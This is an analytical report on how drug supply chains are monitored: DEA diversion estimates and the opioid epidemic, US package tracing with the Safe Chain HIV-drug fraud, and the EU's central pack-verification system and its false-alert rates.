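The smaller number for oxycodone, 43,978 g, is about 0.09% of the quota. It comes mostly from theft and loss reports filed in 2024, which cover employee theft, break-ins, armed robberies and drugs lost in transit. DEA also added information from the inspection that found oxycodone missing from a factory. Known losses of guns from American dealers are about 0.2% of annual sales, but the comparison is loose because that percentage is based on the number of guns and the oxycodone percentage is based on weight.

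The other 302,819 g, or 87% of the oxycodone estimate, comes from prescriptions that look suspicious. The DEA asked the states how many patients met any of three "red flags": getting opioids from three or more prescribers within 90 days, receiving a daily dose above the equivalent of 240 milligrams of morphine, or paying entirely in cash. It then projected the percentage of patients with a red flag in 2026 and multiplied it by forecast national sales.

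Many of these patients may have done nothing wrong. Commenters pointed out that people change doctors, see several specialists or pay cash because they have lost their insurance. The DEA replied that, in its experience, the number of legitimate prescriptions with a red flag would be "minimal", but it offered no data. The DEA had also acknowledged in its proposal that it would need to investigate further before concluding that any of the prescriptions had been diverted.

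The arithmetic also has a problem that seems to push the estimate down. According to the Federal Register notice, DEA divided the number of people with red flags by the whole population of the responding states. To estimate a share of sales, it should have divided by the number of people taking the drug. If 100 people in a town of 1,000 take oxycodone and six of them have a red flag, the flagged group is 0.6% of the town but 6% of the patients, and probably accounts for at least 6% of the oxycodone.

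The fentanyl result suggests that DEA's method itself was flawed, although the notice later calls the figure a percentage of patients, so DEA may only have described the method badly. Red flags contributed only 27 g to the fentanyl estimate. If sales were near the quota, about one fentanyl patient in 27,000 had a red flag, which is very hard to believe of a drug that doctors often give at high doses. The true figure for suspicious prescriptions could therefore be many times higher than the published one.

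DEA says that its sample represents about 112 million people, or 34% of the US population, but the states it lists, which include Texas, Pennsylvania, Ohio, North Carolina and Michigan, have something like 190 million residents in total. Perhaps some states supplied only partial data, or perhaps DEA reused an old population figure.

The method also misses several kinds of diversion. A patient with one doctor, an ordinary dose and good insurance can sell the pills without raising any of the three flags. So can someone who fakes pain to get a prescription. The method doesn't count pills that relatives take from a bathroom cabinet, or thefts that a pharmacy or hospital never notices or chooses not to report. If a corrupt pharmacist sells pills without entering a prescription and hides the gap in the stock records, neither of DEA's two sources will include those pills.

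Illegally manufactured fentanyl, by contrast, is missing because it was never in the closed system. It has caused most American opioid deaths in recent years, so the 0.014% figure for fentanyl, which describes the security of hospital and pharmacy supplies, has almost no bearing on the wider fentanyl problem. Even the 105 g that DEA counts is enough for about 52,000 potentially lethal doses, based on DEA's threshold of 2 milligrams.

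The split between thefts and prescriptions also affects whether quotas are a sensible remedy. Wosinska argues in *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* that diversion happens mostly downstream, in prescribing and dispensing, and that the FDA should take over the quotas. DEA's estimates for oxycodone and hydrocodone support the claim that diversion is mostly downstream. A production cap reduces supply for honest and dishonest buyers alike, whereas an investigation can target a particular clinic.

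### Seventy-six billion pills

The prescription opioid epidemic was the main test of the closed system. From the late 1990s, American doctors prescribed opioids far more freely, partly because manufacturers had persuaded them that the risk of addiction was low. Some clinics, known as pill mills, sold prescriptions to almost anyone, and some pharmacies filled them without asking questions.

The public did not learn how much ARCOS had recorded until July 2019. Thousands of local governments were suing drug companies in a federal court in Ohio, and DEA had given the parties its data. The Washington Post and the owner of the Charleston Gazette-Mail, a West Virginia newspaper, went to court to have the data released, which DEA and the companies opposed. The Post found that companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, or about 35 a year for every person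 in the country. Annual shipments rose from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion over that period. The court later released two more years of data, which brought the total to more than 100 billion.

National totals do not prove diversion, since tens of millions of Americans had legitimate prescriptions, but local figures are much harder to explain. A House of Representatives committee found that distributors sent 20.8 million opioid pills to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, between 2006 and 2016. That is almost 7,000 pills for each of the town's roughly 3,000 residents. The pharmacies also served people from outside the town, but driving a long way to fill an opioid prescription is a well-known warning sign of diversion.

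The companies had reported most of these shipments to ARCOS. Both sides in the lawsuits relied on the data and argued mainly about who should have acted on it.

### Why the records did not stop the shipments

One reason is that most of the shipments were formally in order. A registered distributor sold to a registered pharmacy, which filled prescriptions from registered doctors, and the total stayed within a quota DEA had set. ARCOS did not automatically block a sale when a pharmacy had bought too much. Someone at DEA or the distributor had to notice the pattern, decide it was suspicious and act on it.

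The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that DEA had also raised the oxycodone quota by about 400% between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths were climbing. DEA did not make large cuts until 2017. The quotas followed demand, and in the sales data, demand from pill mills looked much like demand from patients in pain.

The inspector general concluded that DEA had been slow to respond to the epidemic and had made poor use of its data. Firms could file their ARCOS reports as rarely as once a quarter, so the data investigators used might be months old. ARCOS also omitted many of the drugs in the less restricted schedules. The suspicious-order reports were worse. Most firms sent them to local DEA offices in no standard form, and only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors reported to the database at headquarters, so analysts there could not have compared the reports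 with ARCOS.

GAO, the congressional audit office, reported in January 2020 (GAO-20-118) that DEA staff mostly searched ARCOS to support investigations already under way. DEA did only limited work with algorithms that could find questionable patterns in the transactions without a tip. GAO recommended that DEA do more of this analysis and set up proper management of its data. The Post's release contained nearly 380 million transactions, far too many for people to read but not especially hard for a computer to process.

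DEA acted on some of what it saw. From 2005 it met distributors individually to show them suspicious patterns in their sales, and in 2008 it obtained a $13.25 million settlement from McKesson, one of the three largest distributors. But its enforcement then weakened. The Post reported that DEA's immediate suspension orders, which stop a registrant from handling controlled drugs, fell from 65 in fiscal year 2011 to nine in 2014. Some investigators blamed DEA's lawyers for demanding more evidence. In 2016 Congress made the orders harder to obtain, with the support of the drug industry.

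### The distributors' reply

Distributors argued that DEA was blaming them for a pattern that only DEA could see. Suppose a pharmacy buys 20,000 tablets a month from each of five distributors. Each distributor sees a fairly ordinary customer, but DEA can see in ARCOS that the pharmacy is buying 100,000 a month. For most of the epidemic, DEA would not tell a distributor how much its customers were buying elsewhere, saying that other firms' sales were confidential.

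Distributors also complained that the rules were vague. In a GAO survey for a 2015 report, more than half of them wanted more guidance from DEA. DEA had not told them how large an order must be to count as unusual. A firm that refused too many orders could leave cancer patients without pain relief.

The DEA maintained that it could not provide a single threshold for alarming orders, because an order that was normal for a pharmacy beside a cancer hospital would be alarming from a small rural one. Distributors knew their customers and were responsible for checking them. The DEA had also written to every distributor in 2006 and 2007 to explain this duty.

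The distributors' point about missing data is strong where a pharmacy split its orders among several of them, but it does not explain cases in which a single company could see the problem in its own sales records. The House committee found that in 2007 McKesson shipped an average of more than 9,000 hydrocodone pills a day to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people.

Courts have disagreed about distributors' responsibility. In 2022 a federal judge ruled for the three largest distributors in a suit brought by Huntington, West Virginia, and the surrounding county. He found that doctors prescribing in good faith had driven the volume of pills. An appeals court revived the case in 2025. By then the three companies, without admitting wrongdoing, had agreed to pay about $21 billion to settle most of the other claims by states and local governments.

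### A distributor that withheld its reports

The Rochester Drug Cooperative, a wholesaler in New York State, shows how a registrant can mislead DEA while still reporting its sales. According to federal prosecutors, its oxycodone sales rose from 4.7 million tablets in 2012 to 42.2 million in 2016. Some of its customers showed obvious signs of diversion, and its compliance staff identified thousands of potentially suspicious orders during those years, but the company reported only four to DEA.

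In 2019 prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to distribute drugs illegally, defrauding the United States and wilfully failing to file suspicious-order reports. It admitted the conduct, paid a $20 million penalty and accepted outside monitoring in return for deferred prosecution. A jury convicted its former chief executive, Laurence Doud, in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison.

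Comparing the company's sales with its reports of suspicious orders might have exposed it much earlier. A ninefold rise in oxycodone sales should have been visible in ARCOS, and a wholesaler that grows so fast while finding almost nothing suspicious should be inspected. McKesson would have stood out in the same comparison. The Justice Department said McKesson's Colorado warehouse processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious. McKesson paid $150 million in 2017 to settle claims about its reporting nationwide.

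### What has changed

The SUPPORT Act of 2018 addressed two of the system's main weaknesses. It required DEA to create a central database for suspicious orders, which opened in October 2019, and to share more ARCOS data with the industry. Distributors can now look up online how many other firms supply a pharmacy and how much they sell to it. This largely removes the excuse that distributors cannot see the whole pattern of a pharmacy's purchases, and the Act makes them responsible for reviewing the information.

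The delay in reporting is only partly fixed, because firms may still choose between monthly and quarterly reports. In March 2025 the DEA wrote to about 700 manufacturers and distributors to ask them to switch to monthly reporting. Monthly reports are clearly better than quarterly ones for finding a pharmacy that has been overbuying for a year, but they are too slow to stop a single bad shipment.

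It is harder to tell whether DEA now searches the data as GAO wanted. In its 2026 quota order, DEA describes ARCOS as a source for estimating medical need, which is a different task from finding corrupt pharmacies. The definition of a suspicious order still leaves a lot to judgement. DEA proposed more detailed rules in 2020 and published another notice on suspicious-order reporting in July 2026.

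Distributors have become much more cautious. The national settlements require them to monitor their customers more closely, and many now limit how much a pharmacy can order. Pharmacies told DEA that distributors treat an increase in orders as suspicious and may cancel a pharmacy's contract, and that other distributors are then reluctant to take it on. Some pharmacies therefore avoid raising their orders even when they have more patients. Commenters asked DEA to check that distributors were judging orders properly, and to let pharmacies cut off by mistake clear themselves through a voluntary inspection. DEA answered only that its production quotas do not limit what pharmacies may buy, which is true but does not help a pharmacy whose orders have risen because it has begun to serve a hospice.

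## Package tracing of US medicines and the Safe Chain fraud

The DEA's database tracks quantities of drugs, but the Drug Supply Chain Security Act lets companies and the FDA follow individual packages of most prescription medicines. Congress passed the act in 2013 to keep counterfeit, stolen and contaminated drugs away from patients. Its main requirements took effect for large firms only in 2025. Before then, a Maryland wholesaler, Safe Chain Solutions, sold tens of thousands of bottles of HIV medicine that its suppliers had bought from patients on the street. Many of the bottles were genuine and had valid serial numbers, but came with false histories.

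### What travels with a package

Each package carries a product identifier with four parts, normally in a square bar code. The product code is the same on every bottle of a given drug, strength and size. The lot number identifies the production batch, which may include thousands of bottles, usually with the same expiry date. The expiry date is the third part, and the fourth is a serial number that distinguishes individual bottles.

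A firm that sells the package must also give the buyer transaction data, which cover the product, quantity, date, buyer and seller, and include a statement that the seller is authorised to trade and has not knowingly supplied illegitimate goods. In the Act's first decade, sellers also had to pass on a history of earlier sales. The trade calls this set of documents a T3, or a pedigree. It could be on paper or in a PDF, and it only had to identify the medicine by lot, so one document could describe any bottle in the lot.

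Under the newer rules, sellers send the data electronically in the GS1 format, with each package's serial number, but no longer have to pass on the full history. A pharmacy therefore learns only that its wholesaler sold it a particular bottle. If the pharmacy or the FDA suspects a problem, it has to ask the earlier owners for their records, much as ATF does when it traces a gun.

Congress left the data with the firms instead of creating a federal database. This keeps a company's sales figures from its competitors and gives hackers no single target. But if two firms claimed to hold the same bottle, a central database could flag the conflict, whereas in the American system someone has to think to ask both firms.

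Firms can check a product identifier with the manufacturer through an industry network called the Verification Router Service. But the check only confirms that the manufacturer issued that identifier. Gilead, which makes several leading HIV medicines, warns pharmacies on its page *Authorized Distributors* that a positive response cannot by itself show that a medicine is legitimate. A bottle that a patient has sold on the street will pass, because Gilead made it. Unlike European pharmacies, American ones do not have to retire a serial number when they dispense the package.

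The Act therefore also relies on ordinary duties. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, companies must trade only with authorised partners, keep transaction records for six years, and quarantine and investigate suspect medicines.

### The deadlines and the small pharmacies

The FDA has repeatedly delayed enforcement of electronic tracing.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | The Act became law, with ten years to prepare for electronic tracing of packages |
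| 2015 | Firms began passing on transaction papers by lot |
| November 2018 | FDA began enforcing serial numbers on packages, a year late |
| November 2023 | The ten years ended, but FDA allowed one more |
| May 2025 | FDA's later exemption ended for manufacturers |
| August 2025 | The exemption ended for wholesalers |
| November 2025 | The exemption ended for larger pharmacies |
| 27 November 2027 | The exemption is due to end for small pharmacies |

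*Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August deadline* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that companies and lawmakers had asked for more time because they feared shortages. That fear was reasonable, because a pharmacy that cannot match a bottle to its data may have to set the bottle aside, and a patient may go home without the medicine.

Small pharmacies were supposed to comply by November 2026, but FDA has given them another year. FDA needs the time to finish assessing their readiness, publish the results for comment and hold a public meeting, according to its page *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. A pharmacy counts as small if the company that owns it employs no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians. Small pharmacies do not have to apply for the exemption or tell FDA that they are using it.

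Over 500 pharmacies and other small dispensers answered FDA's survey, according to the National Community Pharmacists Association (NCPA), which represents independent pharmacies. That is a small fraction of the country's independents, and respondents may be better organised than the rest. In *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026), NCPA reminds its members that the exemption is partial and that members must still deal with authorised partners, keep or have access to transaction data, and investigate suspect products.

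### How accurate the data are

Eglovitch reports that the median rate of accurate data exchange for individual items was 98.5% in an early June 2025 survey of members of the Healthcare Distribution Alliance, the wholesalers' trade association. This is the best-known measure of data quality, but a median does not show how poor the worst firms' data were or what share of all packages had errors.

Small error rates matter because the trade is so large. Drug Topics' *Navigating the DSCSA Road Throughout 2026* (2026), which draws on an interview with Matt Sample of the wholesaler Cencora, illustrates this with a hypothetical error rate of 0.05%. In a country that moves over 5 billion products a year, that rate would produce 2.5 million problem packages annually. The 1.5% error rate implied by the 2025 median would produce 75 million if it applied to every package, though data quality has probably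 improved since then.

Pharmacies were further behind than wholesalers. The Partnership for DSCSA Governance, an industry body that works with FDA, surveyed 30 pharmacies in June 2025 and found that 39% routinely received complete data from at least 80% of their suppliers. In September, it surveyed 73 pharmacies and the share was 70%. Much of the improvement is probably real, because wholesalers' exemption ended between the two surveys, but the samples were small and the second was more than twice as large. Some pharmacies also told the Partnership that missing or incomplete data had delayed up to tens of thousands of prescriptions.

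Most of the errors that firms described to the Partnership were mundane: misrouted files, bar codes that would not scan, and shipments that did not match their data. Staff who deal with such errors every day may come to assume that a mismatch caused by fraud is just another mistake.

### How Safe Chain sold diverted medicine

Brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd founded Safe Chain, a licensed wholesaler, and owned it with Adam Brosius. Its license and real customers made it useful to people who had HIV medicine but could not lawfully sell it to a pharmacy.

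The medicine came from patients. HIV drugs cost thousands of dollars a month in the United States, but insurers or public programmes often pay nearly all the bill, so a patient who needs cash can sell a bottle that cost the patient little or nothing. Peter Khaim, who ran a supplier called Boulevard 9229, testified that he bought bottles on the street, removed the patients' labels and shipped the bottles to Safe Chain in cardboard boxes, some of which he had found in the trash. Safe Chain bought more than $35 million of drugs from Boulevard and more than $42 million from another supplier, Gentek, according to the press release *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*. When a pharmacy dispensed one of these bottles, an insurer paid for the same medicine a second time.

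Safe Chain paid its black-market suppliers $92.8 million between April 2020 and September 2021. In *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*, prosecutors put the number of bottles at more than 28,000. The true number is probably higher, because their *Sentencing Memorandum and Response to Defendants' Objections* (2026) gives the same figure for Gilead's brands alone, which Safe Chain sold to 363 pharmacies. The prices also suggest a higher number. If Safe Chain had bought only 28,000 bottles, it would have paid about $3,300 for each, close to the full retail price of Gilead's Biktarvy, yet Khaim was selling to Safe Chain at 20–30% below list price.

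In May 2020, pharmacies began complaining that some bottles were dirty or already open. By August, customers were reporting bottles with the wrong drugs inside, and pharmacies reported this at least a dozen times. One patient, Gustavo Borja, lost consciousness for 24 hours after taking tablets from a bottle labelled as HIV medicine that contained the antipsychotic Seroquel.

Safe Chain's own compliance staff also found the false papers. The director of compliance, Abigail Divilio, discovered in late September 2020 that Boulevard's T3s were false. Her department also checked a T3 from another supplier, Synergy, with the distributor named on it, which replied that the document was false and that it would tell FDA. Synergy then supplied two more false T3s. The compliance staff accepted the last one, and Safe Chain went on to buy more than $6.7 million of drugs from Synergy. The U.S. government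 presented evidence that Patrick Boyd helped Synergy with its papers and that Charles Boyd coached Khaim. Keeping records at separate firms gives little protection when the buyer helps the seller falsify them.

FDA inspected Safe Chain in 2022 and sent it a warning letter in June 2023, because the company could not show that it had systems for verifying suspect medicines. Prosecutors brought charges a year later. Brosius pleaded guilty and received 97 months in prison. In October 2025 a jury convicted the Boyd brothers of conspiracy, wire fraud and selling misbranded drugs, but acquitted Patrick on one of eight counts, according to the court's judgment. In March 2026 the judge sentenced Patrick to 18 years and Charles to 20, and ordered them to forfeit $21.85 million. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, which campaigns against counterfeit drugs, lists the case as under appeal, and the appeals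 court does not appear to have ruled.

### How the false histories came to light

Gilead learned of the problem in August 2020, when a pharmacy in Brawley, California, reported that a customer had found Tylenol in a bottle of Biktarvy, according to BioSpace. The pharmacy had bought the bottle from Safe Chain. Gilead investigated, and its lawsuit named about 140 companies and people in 13 states.

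A false T3 has to name an earlier seller, and Gilead could check that name against its own records. It told the court in a 2021 declaration that only sixteen distributors could buy Biktarvy or Descovy directly from it, so a T3 showing any other first buyer had to be false. If the T3 named an authorised distributor, Gilead could ask that company whether it had made the sale. For example, a Texas pharmacy had papers tracing its Biktarvy through a wholesaler called Scripts to AmerisourceBergen, an authorised distributor, but Gilead said the papers were fake.

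Gilead could also trace a bottle separately by its serial number. Gilead could look up which distributor had received the bottle, and the distributor could look up which pharmacy had bought it. If the T3 showed a different route, at least one account was wrong. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Gilead's case against an alleged $250-million counterfeiting ring* (2022) describes this investigation as one of the more prominent in America to use the Act's tracing records.

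The work was slow. At the Boyds' trial, Nicole Wolfe of the drugmaker ViiV described checking 87 pages of T3s against her company's sales records, one document at a time. She found no matches.

Gilead alleges that the wider network sold pharmacies 85,247 bottles with falsified papers over two years. Pharmaphorum reports that Gilead seized thousands of bottles at 17 sites in nine states, so pharmacies had probably dispensed most of the rest. Pharmaceutical Commerce wrote that more than 85,000 were seized, apparently confusing bottles sold with bottles seized. Gilead attributes 54,000 bottles to Scripts, according to IPWatchdog's *Gilead Wins Injunction in Counterfeit HIV Meds Case* (2023). If the counts cover the same period, Scripts and Safe Chain together sold nearly all of the 85,247. These sales figures are allegations, and Safe Chain settled Gilead's suit in February 2024, but a federal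 judge found in 2023 that Gilead was likely to win against Scripts.

Gilead valued the diverted bottles at $250 million, or about $125 million a year, while Biktarvy and Descovy together brought in over $10 billion a year. This gives a very rough leakage rate of a little over 1% of sales. The two amounts may use different prices, and the sales may include other countries. The estimate also leaves out bottles that Gilead did not find.

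### Would electronic tracing have stopped it?

ArentFox Schiff argues that exchanging serial numbers electronically makes transaction documents harder to fabricate and mismatches easier to spot. The Safe Chain case is not evidence against this, because the sales took place in 2020 and 2021, at least two years before the law required companies to exchange package-level data and about four years before FDA enforced that requirement on wholesalers.

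Under today's rules, one of Boulevard's bottles could reach a second pharmacy without raising an alert. A pharmacy in New York dispenses the bottle, the patient sells it, and Boulevard sells it to Safe Chain with an electronic record that includes the correct serial number. The Boyds know the record is false and accept it. Safe Chain then sends the bottle to a pharmacy in another state, with a file that matches the label. If that pharmacy checks the number with Gilead, Gilead confirms it.

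The fraud shows up only when somebody requests a full trace. Boulevard claims to have bought the bottle from an authorised distributor, but the distributor's records show a sale to the New York pharmacy. From the summer of 2020, pharmacies were opening bottles and finding the wrong drugs, so they had good reason to request traces. With electronic records, they could have exposed the false histories in days, and a computer could have done Wolfe's comparison almost instantly.

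Electronic tracing would also have made lying riskier. One plausible T3 could cover many bottles from the same lot under the old rules, but the new rules would have required Safe Chain and its suppliers to make a separate false entry for each of at least 28,000 bottles. The records of a distributor outside the conspiracy could have contradicted any of those entries.

But someone still has to investigate the alerts. Safe Chain sold about 20,000 Gilead bottles a year. If each bottle had raised an alert, these would have made up less than 1% of the 2.5 million alerts in Cencora's illustration. Better data would also not have persuaded the owners to stop, since they kept buying for about a year after their director of compliance discovered that the papers were false. Electronic tracing would probably have ended the fraud sooner, perhaps by many months, but it probably would not have prevented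 the fraud.

Pharmacies could have avoided many of these bottles with two simpler checks, neither of which requires a serial number. Gilead publishes a list of its authorised distributors, and Safe Chain was not on it. Gilead also sells each medicine to all its distributors at one list price, so a wholesaler that regularly offers Biktarvy at 5–10% less, as Safe Chain did, ought to have a good explanation. However, a pharmacy that benefits from the discount has little incentive to make either check.

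### Resale between small pharmacies

A newer case comes closer to testing the current system. Gilead's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2026), filed in April, accuses a group of mostly New York pharmacies of buying HIV medicine from patients and reselling it to other pharmacies through online marketplaces. The courts have not yet tested these allegations.

The marketplaces admit only licensed pharmacies and usually hide the seller's name until the medicine arrives. Gilead therefore had a cooperating pharmacist buy twelve bottles between December 2025 and February 2026, at 15–53% below list price. Most arrived with obvious signs of earlier use, such as residue from a patient's label. Gilead used serial numbers to trace at least ten of the twelve to other pharmacies or, in one case, a medical institution. One bottle had gone from Gilead to the distributor McKesson and then to a Philadelphia pharmacy,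 which confirmed dispensing it to a patient in October 2025. A pharmacy in Queens sold the same bottle online two months later.

The serial numbers were strong evidence here, but they did not stop the sale. By December 2025, FDA's exemptions had ended for manufacturers, wholesalers and larger pharmacies. The accused sellers were small storefronts, several of which Gilead's investigators found closed during business hours. They were probably small enough to still qualify for an exemption, though Gilead does not say that any relied on it.

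The cooperating pharmacist phoned three of the sellers to ask for the bottles' histories, but the calls went to voicemail and nobody rang back. These sellers apparently did not need to forge anything. If every pharmacy had to send electronic data with each resale, a missing file would be a clear warning, but as long as small pharmacies are exempt, a buyer may see nothing unusual in it. A permanent exception also applies when one pharmacy supplies another to meet a specific patient's need, so some sales will lack tracing data even after November 2027. NCPA advises its members that they must still confirm the other pharmacy is an authorised trading partner.

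That check might not have caught these sellers, because the marketplaces required proof of a licence. Gilead alleges that members of one family opened at least eight pharmacies over four years, most of them in the names of different relatives and open for only a few months. Six of them sold about $26 million of Gilead's medicines on one marketplace. A pharmacy might already have closed by the time anyone traced a bottle back to it.

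Another allegation shows what a serial check can catch. In March 2026, a New Jersey pharmacy allegedly returned an expired bottle of Biktarvy to Gilead for credit. The label gave an expiry date of January 2026, but Gilead's records for that lot gave January 2024, which was too old for a refund. The pharmacy also claimed to have bought the bottle from McKesson, which had never received any of that lot from Gilead. Gilead could detect both false claims from its own records. A bottle bought on the street with an unaltered label has no such mismatch, so Gilead has to learn from a pharmacy that it was once dispensed to a patient.

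Extending the rules to small pharmacies would make such resales riskier, but it would also cost money and could leave honest pharmacies with bottles they cannot dispense. The extra year is easier to justify for a pharmacy that only buys from a major wholesaler and dispenses to patients than for one that regularly resells expensive medicines to other pharmacies. FDA's exemption depends on the number of staff, so it treats both alike.

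## The European Union's central check on medicine packs

When a pharmacy in the European Union dispenses a prescription pack, it checks the pack's number against a shared system of databases and marks the number as used. A bottle like those Safe Chain resold would therefore fail the check at the second pharmacy if the first had scanned it.

The Falsified Medicines Directive of 2011 required this system, which began operating in February 2019. By late 2025 it connected 31 countries, including a few outside the EU. Under the directive, a medicine is falsified if its identity, source or history is misrepresented, so the definition includes genuine medicines with false papers. The European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), a non-profit that the industry set up in 2015, runs the central hub.

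### From the factory to the pharmacy counter

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) sets out the detailed rules. The manufacturer prints a square bar code on each pack, with the same four details as on an American package, and fits a tamper-evident seal. The serial number is random, so a forger has less than a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a valid one.

Before a pack goes on sale, the company that holds the medicine's licence uploads its serial number. The national repository in each country where the company plans to sell the pack stores the number. The hub keeps the product and batch details but no serial numbers, and passes queries between countries. If a Spanish pharmacist scans a pack meant for Portugal, the Spanish repository finds no match and sends the query through the hub to the Portuguese one. Repositories must answer 95% of queries within 300 milliseconds,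 because a customer is usually waiting.

If the number is valid and unused, the pharmacist decommissions the pack and hands over the medicine. Checking any other pack with the same number should then raise an alert. A pharmacist who decommissions a pack by mistake can reverse this within ten days, but only on the same premises and only if no patient has received the pack.

Wholesalers check far fewer packs. They must scan returned packs and packs bought from a wholesaler that the licence holder has not appointed, but not packs that come straight from the manufacturer. The system therefore shows that a pack left the factory and that somebody dispensed it, but often not who held it in between. It records much less about custody than the American system is meant to, though it has the advantage of an automatic check when the pack is dispensed.

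### The fake Ozempic pens

In October 2023, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) warned that wholesalers in the EU and the United Kingdom had received fake pens of the diabetes medicine Ozempic, in packs carrying batch and serial numbers from genuine Ozempic. The American system, which checks the numbers with the manufacturer, would have passed them. But the genuine packs had already been decommissioned, according to the French regulator ANSM, so the copied codes raised an alert.

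EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches* reports that an official laboratory found insulin glulisine in suspect pens instead of semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic. A patient who injects insulin unknowingly can suffer a dangerous drop in blood sugar. The British regulator's *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (MHRA, 2023) reports that the pens found there had come from legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany, and that none had reached UK patients. The check worked, but only after the fakes had passed through legal wholesalers.

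The system can also flag the wrong pack. When two packs share a number, the first one to reach a pharmacy passes. If that pack is the fake, a patient may take it weeks before the genuine pack fails the check, and investigators then have to work out which pack was fake.

The larger gap is outside the legal trade. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) reports that most falsified medicines that authorities detect are in the illegal supply chain, often on unauthorised websites. Online sellers of fake pills have no reason to scan them. Pharmaceutical Executive's *The Challenge of Taking on Falsified Medicines in Europe* (2023) reports that community pharmacists complain the system "can do nothing to tackle the real cause of the problem". They are right about online sales, but legislators designed the bar codes to protect people who use legal pharmacies.

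The central check catches only some stolen medicine. In one case that the European Commission describes, a colon-cancer drug stolen from hospitals was manipulated and returned to the legal chain under false credentials. A stolen pack's number stays valid until someone decommissions the pack or marks it as stolen, so the pharmacist also has to check the seal.

### More scanning, fewer alerts

None of this helps if nobody scans the pack. Use of the system has improved a lot since the early years.

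| Date | Packs decommissioned | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| About September 2019 | Not available | About 3% |
| January 2023 | About 72% | About 0.18% |
| September 2023 | 74% | 0.14% |
| December 2025 | 90.01% | 0.08% |

The 2019 rate comes from *Track & Trace*, a trade news item that cites EMVO. The 2025 figures come from Queirós's slide presentation *EMVO and EMVS Update*, which also reports that decommissioning has risen 18% and alerts have fallen 56% since January 2023. The January 2023 row is calculated from those changes. The 18% is taken as percentage points because the resulting starting figure of 72% fits the later 74% better than the 76% that a relative increase would imply.

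The September 2023 alert rate is from the European Commission's *Minutes of the 38th Expert Group on the delegated act* (2023). That month, 26% of packs were not decommissioned when pharmacies and hospitals dispensed them. By December 2025 the share was just under 10%. Mjaanes's *European Medicines Verification Organisation* (2025) lists EMVO's volume as about 10 billion packs a year. If the December 2025 share applies to all of them, about a billion packs a year still miss the final scan. These numbers are approximate because EMVO cannot directly observe when an unscanned pack is dispensed. The membership also changed when Northern Ireland left in 2024 and Greece joined in 2025.

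The number of unconnected pharmacies fell from 3,967 at the end of 2022 to six in early 2024, but many of the 116,000 connected pharmacies were not using the system properly. Among hospitals and other healthcare institutions, 760 (10.5%) were still unconnected.

Reduced scanning is unlikely to explain the fall in alerts since 2023, because decommissioning rose over the same period.

### Eleven million alerts

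An alert rate of 0.08% sounds negligible, but the system is enormous. Queirós gives a volume of about 14 billion transactions a year. If the rate applies to all of them, the number of alerts is:

0.0008 × 14,000,000,000 = 11,200,000 a year

EMA, by contrast, had counted 11 confirmed falsifications between 2019 and the European Commission's report in July 2024, or about two a year. Dividing annual alerts by annual confirmed falsifications gives 5.6 million alerts for every confirmed case. This ratio shows the scale of the problem, but it does not measure the chance that an alert is real.

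The number of alerts is uncertain because Queirós does not define a transaction or say what the alert rate is a percentage of. One pack can probably generate several transactions, for example when a wholesaler verifies it and a pharmacy later decommissions it. If the rate applies to the 10 billion packs rather than to transactions, there are 8 million alerts a year.

The count of cases leaves out much more. It covers only medicines that the EU authorises centrally, while national authorities handle the rest and classify cases in their own ways. It also omits undetected falsifications, and one case can involve hundreds or thousands of packs, each of which may raise an alert. The periods differ too, since the alert estimate uses the rate for December 2025 and the cases date from years when the rate was higher.

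Most alerts are false even under generous assumptions. If there were ten times as many cases as EMA counted, and each involved 1,000 packs that raised alerts, about 20,000 alerts a year would be real, or one in 560.

The cause is that fakes are so rare. If every fake pack raises an alert and 0.08% of genuine packs do too, an alert multiplies the odds that a pack is fake by 1 ÷ 0.0008, or 1,250. But if only one pack in 10 million is fake, a pack that raises an alert still has only about a one in 8,000 chance of being fake. Most alerts from tracked AI chips would also be false if errors were much more common than diversion.

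Better data can reduce the number of alerts considerably. In Finland, about 0.01% of verifications triggered an alert in 2025, according to Fimvo (2026), which runs the Finnish system. That is about 45 alerts on a typical weekday, when there are about 450,000 verifications. Finland's rate suggests that most alerts elsewhere come from avoidable errors. But if every country matched it, there would still be about 1.4 million alerts a year, nearly all of them probably false.

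### Why some pharmacists stopped scanning

A pharmacist who assumes an alert is a mistake will almost always be right. Alerts usually occur because a company uploads the wrong data or forgets to upload a batch, a scanner misreads the code, or someone scans the same pack twice.

These errors must have been very frustrating in the early period. At today's volume, a 3% alert rate would mean 420 million alerts a year, or more than nine a day for each of the 124,251 pharmacies that Mjaanes lists. At 0.08%, each pharmacy would get about one every four days. Both per-pharmacy estimates are somewhat high because hospitals and wholesalers also scan packs.

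The rules forbid pharmacists from supplying a pack when the check suggests it may be fake. Some pharmacists told the Commission's consultants that they had stopped decommissioning packs because the alerts caused delays and annoyed patients. Ilaria Passarani, who heads the pharmacists' main European lobby group, told Pharmaceutical Executive that if false alerts kept stock off the shelves, thousands of patients a day would go without their medicines.

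A pharmacy that skips the scan may miss a fake pack. If the pack is genuine, its number stays active after the patient has taken the medicine, so a fake with the same number could later pass the check at another pharmacy.

To keep medicines available, countries allowed a "stabilisation period" in which pharmacists could dispense a pack despite an alert if they had examined the packaging carefully. This was sensible when most alerts came from missing data, but it meant that a fake in convincing packaging could raise an alert and still reach a patient. Countries extended the period several times. In September 2023, Commission officials told national regulators that they would no longer tolerate the practice, but six member states still allowed it in March 2024.

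Belgium adopted stricter rules once its alert rate was low enough. A pharmacy there must quarantine a pack that raises an alert until someone finds the cause, although it can ask for an exemption if a patient urgently needs the medicine. Regulators inspect pharmacies that cause too many alerts, according to the European Commission's minutes. The timing mattered because quarantining every suspect pack in 2019 would have emptied shelves.

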